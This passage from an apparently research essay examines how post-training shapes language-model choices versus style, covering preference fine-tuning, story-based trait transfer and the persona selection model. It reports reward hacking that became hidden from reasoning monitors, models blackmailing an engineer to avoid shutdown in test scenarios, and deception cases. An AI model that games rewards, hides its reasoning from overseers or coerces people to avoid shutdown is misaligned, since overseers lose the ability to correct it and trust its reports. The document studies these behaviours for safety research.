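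Some of these rows are better evidence of a disposition than others. Asking another question is as much a conversational habit as a choice, and a model that has learned to sound considerate may ask more questions for that reason alone. Accepting a proposal or picking a machine commits the model to something, although no real money or travel depended on it. Lost ability probably doesn't explain the differences, since 22 of the 24 changes in accuracy on ordinary benchmarks were smaller than 1.2 points. But the direction of an effect could vary between models. Thinking versions chose the less variable of two lotteries more often than Feeling versions in three models but not in the fourth.

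These experiments show that a modest amount of preference training can alter a model's choices, and that a questionnaire can rank two interventions very differently from a test of whether their effects last. They don't measure the change from base model to assistant, because the starting models were already assistants.

#### When words and conduct move apart

Training can also make a model say less about a behaviour without making it do less of it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalised shortcuts, which are ways to earn the reward without properly doing the task. By accident, the penalty also applied to the reasoning the model wrote before its answers. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% rarer in that reasoning, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

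Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also measures conduct. Solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common over the same run. If shortcuts themselves grew at that rate, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end, with silent ones rising from about 11 to 46 and openly mentioned ones falling only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted words would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

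Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the fall. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, and the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

Written reasoning may also become less informative even without such a penalty. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model can plan without writing the plan down, a reader who finds no stated intention has only weak evidence that the model has no such intention.

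### Changing the format and the task

A model may also choose consistently only because the test always has the same form. For example, the disclaimers that Maczan counted became much rarer without the chat template. A test of caution should therefore present the same decision as a chat question, a multiple-choice item, an email to draft and an action in a longer task, and then change the subject from investments to, say, medicine or home repairs. A difference that appears only in chat is part of the chat register, even if it concerns what the model recommends.

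*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment in which a preference transferred from one format to another. A model added narration to dialogues in which a helper either assists with a spreadsheet or comforts someone in trouble. In one set of stories, the helper's body language suggests that they like spreadsheets and dislike giving emotional support, and in another set it suggests the reverse. The helper never states a preference and always gives good advice.

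The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight assistant, on 4,000 stories from one set at a time. Then they asked it in ordinary chat to choose between two tasks.

| Share choosing the first task | Before fine-tuning | Neutral stories | Helper likes spreadsheets | Helper dislikes spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets or emotional support | 36% | 43% | 66% | 16% |
| Logic puzzles or comforting films and books | 38% | 36% | 61% | 32% |

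Fine-tuning on any stories can shift the answers somewhat, so the neutral stories are the fairest baseline. Compared with that baseline, the stories about liking spreadsheets raised the choice of spreadsheets by 23 points, and the stories about disliking them lowered it by 27. The liking also carried over to logic puzzles, which never appeared in the stories, but the dislike hardly did, lowering the choice of puzzles by only 4 points.

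The helpers never expressed the preference, so the assistant did not acquire it by copying their speech. This shows that a model can acquire a tendency to choose without an obvious change in the style of its replies, so two models with the same tone may have different dispositions. However, the test measured only which task the assistant said it would choose, not whether it put less effort into a task it disliked.

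#### How far does alignment training carry over?

Developers face the same question when they try to train good conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used a test that puts a model in a fictional dilemma where it can, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained older Claude models to advise users facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misconduct on the test fell to about zero, even though the models had not faced the dilemmas themselves in that training. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

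Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on replies that included ethical deliberation reduced the rate of blackmail from 22% to 3%, while training on the same replies without the deliberation reduced it only to 15%. It also reports that three million tokens of advice raised the test score as much as 85 million tokens of material that resembled the test. A researcher who looked only at that test would have rated those two datasets as equally good, and would have needed the audits to find out which one had changed more than the test score.

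Lindsey thinks that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some kinds of training transferred widely but the most obvious kind transferred little. Researchers therefore can't assume transfer. If an assistant is more honest than its base model on one set of test questions, they can safely conclude only that it is more honest on questions of that sort.

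### Giving opposing instructions

If post-training changed only a model's default manner, telling the model to behave differently should remove the difference. Liu and colleagues tested this by prompting each trained version for the opposite preference.

In the slot-machine task, the model has seen one result from one machine and three from another. The Feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B picks the less familiar machine in 31.3% of cases, compared with 74.3% for the starting model. With the Thinking prompt, the figures are 66.3% and 78.6%. The share of the training effect that survives the prompt is

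$$r=\frac{66.3-78.6}{31.3-74.3}=\frac{-12.3}{-43.0}\approx 0.29$$

so the instruction removed about 70% of the effect. What remains is still a fair-sized difference between two models that have the same prompt, task and output format.

The trained preference kept its direction in 73.9% of 138 such comparisons and reversed in 26.1%. The 73.9% does not necessarily show strong persistence, because Liu and colleagues counted an effect as retained even if it became much weaker. They also measured its direction against the starting model without a prompt, which confuses the strength of the training with the strength of the prompt. For example, the starting model chose the riskier of two lotteries in 54.5% of cases, the Feeling version in 69.7%, and the Feeling version with the Thinking prompt in 24.4%. This counts as a reversal because 24.4% is below 54.5%. But if the prompt alone had lowered the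 starting model's share to 15%, the training would still be adding about 9 points. The fairer comparison gives both models the same opposing prompt, as in the calculation of $r$.

With a base model, worked examples of the opposing behaviour can replace the instruction, as long as both models receive them.

Habits of style can also persist despite instructions to change them, so persistence is evidence of a disposition only when the test measures a choice. A preference that disappears on request may still have been stable until then, because a model strongly disposed to follow instructions will often give up its other preferences when told to.

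### Retraining with the same prompts and another teacher

The remaining test is to keep the SFT prompts but replace the teacher, the model that wrote the replies. If a trait changes with the teacher, it came from the replies rather than the prompts or pretraining.

After its SFT-only experiment traced many of Gemini's safety-relevant traits to pretraining and SFT combined, Google DeepMind trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts, drawn at random from Olmo 3's SFT data. The replies came from the original Olmo data in one run and from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1 in the others.

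The tests covered three traits of Gemini:

- **Date confusion.** The model doubts that the year is really 2026 when it summarises documents from that year.
- **Blackmail.** The model uses compromising information in a contrived office scenario.
- **Negative emotion.** The model expresses distress after a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini wrote the replies and went away with the Olmo data. With the Kimi and GLM replies, the new models' scores again moved towards their teachers', although the new models were less confused about dates and more inclined to blackmail than their teachers. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed and depended little on who wrote the replies.

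#### Why filtering failed

Deleting the training examples that might teach an unwanted trait does not always remove it. DeepMind tested this for blackmail, using the 540 prompts where a reply involved role-play. The trained model blackmailed when Gemini wrote only the replies to those prompts and the rest came from the Olmo data, but not when the sources were swapped. Yet when the researchers dropped the 540 prompts and kept Gemini's replies to all the others, blackmail hardly changed. They found the same pattern for date confusion with 734 prompts where a reply mentioned a date.

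A plausible reason is that deletion leaves the model without guidance for those situations, so it falls back on what it learned from the remaining replies, while another teacher's replies show it a different way to respond. DeepMind can't yet tell whether the remaining replies convey a character that would blackmail or contain milder forms of the same behaviour. Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up its teacher's traits from unrelated data, is an unlikely explanation because it requires both models to have started from the same initial weights, and Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro did not.

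Changing the teacher changes both the style and content of the replies, so this test alone can't separate the two. But it does identify the source of a trait, which can change how we interpret the trait. DeepMind thinks Gemini often blackmails in this scenario because it tends to role-play, and that the new model learned to role-play from it. If so, the score may reflect a readiness to go along with a dramatic story more than a tendency to coerce people. Presenting the same opportunity in an ordinary work task would help distinguish these explanations. Ability also affects the score. Olmo 3 after its own SFT hardly ever noticed that blackmail was possible, so its clean record is weak evidence about its dispositions.

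### What does post-training select?

The evidence is consistent with at least three accounts of what post-training does to a base model. One, a version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that post-training selects a format for knowledge and behaviour the base model already has.

The best argument for this is how little it takes to get helpful replies from a base model. Hewitt and colleagues got some with three hand-written rules, and Lin and colleagues got good ones with a prompt containing three examples. The assistant's manner can also disappear when the chat format is removed. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat markers, the model produced the closing lines of a data file that might have contained that sentence, much as a base model would.

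But format alone doesn't explain every difference, because several remain when the format is the same. Liu and colleagues held the output format fixed and still found different choices. Gemini 3 Flash blackmailed at different rates depending on which of two sets of replies it was fine-tuned on, though both sets responded to the same 10,000 prompts in the form of helpful answers. Marks and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when given the start of a document with instructions for making anthrax, even though the document had no chat format.

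The account is more convincing about where the assistant's knowledge and fluency come from than about its choices. Defenders could reconcile it with these results by widening "format" to include what the assistant recommends and refuses, but the term would then cover the dispositions it was meant to exclude.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues defend a different view, the persona selection model. In pretraining, a network learns to write many characters, because predicting a novel or a forum thread requires some idea of who is speaking and what they want. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. The Assistant's traits, such as its preferences and sense of humour, largely determine how the finished system behaves.

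One version of this idea treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. If $c$ is a possible character, $x$ a prompt and $y$ the reply in the training data, then

$$p(c\mid x,y)=\frac{p(y\mid x,c)\,p(c)}{\sum_{c'}p(y\mid x,c')\,p(c')}$$

Suppose a model starts with a 98% probability that the Assistant is honest and 2% that it is malicious. An honest programmer who receives an ordinary request writes code with a security hole 1% of the time, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. After a single example of insecure code, the probability of a malicious character is

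$$\frac{0.50\times0.02}{0.50\times0.02+0.01\times0.98}\approx 0.51$$

Now suppose the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, and both characters would provide it 90% of the time. The same code is then not evidence for either character, and the probability stays at 2%.

Similarly, fine-tuning real models on insecure code has made them express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to programming. This broad change does not occur when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code. It is hard to explain why a sentence in the user's message should matter so much if fine-tuning is just practice in writing a certain kind of code.

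The model also explains some odd features of assistants' replies. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies", although its developers had no reason to teach it that it has a body. We would expect such slips if the Assistant draws on human characters. The Assistant Axis is also consistent with this account, since a similar direction already exists in a base model.

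Under the persona selection model, style and disposition are harder in principle to measure separately. If a single character trait produces both a careful tone and careful choices, training on one should affect the other. Equalising the tone of the replies would then remove some of the evidence for a real disposition along with the distracting differences in tone.

#### Objections to the character account

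Some of the traits in *Story Imprinting* are hard to attribute to a character from pretraining. In the fine-tuning stories for one experiment, helpful human characters start talking about bees whenever someone tells them not to do something, and dismissive characters start talking about crows. After fine-tuning, the assistant showed the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of its conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. The stories are in the third person and contain no AI, so they give no direct evidence about who the Assistant is. Pretraining is also unlikely to have supplied a character who talks about bees when told not to do something.

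The paper suggests that the model learns to link an internal state to a behaviour, and then shows that behaviour in any situation that produces a similar enough internal state. Resemblance between characters matters because it makes these states similar. In another experiment, the assistant adopted quirks from helpers with belongings from elite universities in 49.6% of conversations, compared with 21.7% for helpers from other universities. The assistant's expertise may make its internal states resemble those of characters from elite universities, even though it was not trained to have attended one.

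Supporters of the character account can cite much of this as evidence for their view, because they would expect something close to transfer by resemblance between characters. They could say that the model learned something new about helpful people and then applied it to the Assistant. The objection is also slightly weaker because, in the main training format, the assistant wrote each story in its own turn after a user asked for one. A base model trained on the stories as plain documents showed a similar pattern, though the transfer was much weaker when the researchers mixed in text like that used in pretraining.

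DeepMind's results make it unlikely that a single variable determines how "like Gemini" a model is. If one did, Gemini's traits should appear and disappear together, but date confusion and blackmail varied with the teacher model, while negative emotion didn't.

The account also risks explaining too much. When Claude Haiku 4.5 called 3 + 5 = 8 incorrect and then correct within one reply, Marks and colleagues suggested that the network was trying and failing to portray a consistent character. That may be right, but the same explanation could cover almost any unexpected behaviour. They acknowledge that they don't know how complete the account is, and they describe a case it would miss. Suppose training teaches a network to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to write a character who lies, or switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case,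 the system deceives the user although none of its characters is dishonest, and a test of the Assistant's honesty might find nothing wrong.

### Is the assistant character privileged?

A base model writes the user's and the assistant's lines in the same way, as text by two speakers. Post-training treats them differently. SFT usually counts only the assistant's words in the loss, and reinforcement learning rewards the assistant for results as well as for plausible text. After enough of this training, the Assistant might no longer be just one of many characters to the network, and its preferences might influence the text the network writes for other speakers.

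Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that offers two tasks and leaves the choice to a coin flip. Heads means a probability problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails means helping to poison a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, including some with heads and tails swapped, Claude still favoured the result that led to the task it liked, on average, whereas the base model usually gave each result a probability of around 50%. A fair coin would land on each side equally often whatever the Assistant preferred, and the user was the one reporting the result.

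Two possible explanations for this result don't require the Assistant to have a special status. Post-training may have made the Assistant's traits more common in everything the network writes, including other characters' lines. Marks and colleagues call this persona leakage. Or the network may have learned to write stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. In their example of the poem about cats, the text that followed showed no trace of the Assistant, which suggests that its influence has limits.

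*Story Imprinting* provides evidence that the default Assistant doesn't have privileged access, compared with other characters, to what the network learns from stories. When a system prompt made the fine-tuned assistant dismissive, it began to show the dismissive characters' quirk instead of the helpful characters' quirk. A base model with no post-training showed largely the same pattern after fine-tuning on the same stories. In preliminary experiments, stories about AIs did not transfer their traits significantly better than stories about humans. These experiments provide less evidence about whether the Assistant's preferences affect other characters' lines, which the coin experiment measured.

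A stronger test would give the user a preference that conflicts with the Assistant's. The message could say that the user is hoping for tails, and both tasks could be harmless so that refusal training doesn't affect the result. If the model still predicts the outcome the Assistant prefers, researchers could repeat the test on the checkpoint from each training stage to see when the bias begins. They could also run it on a network trained to write the user's turns, such as those of Naous and colleagues. If that network predicted the outcome the user prefers, the bias would come from training one speaker more than the others, and the Assistant would be special only as the character that developers usually train.
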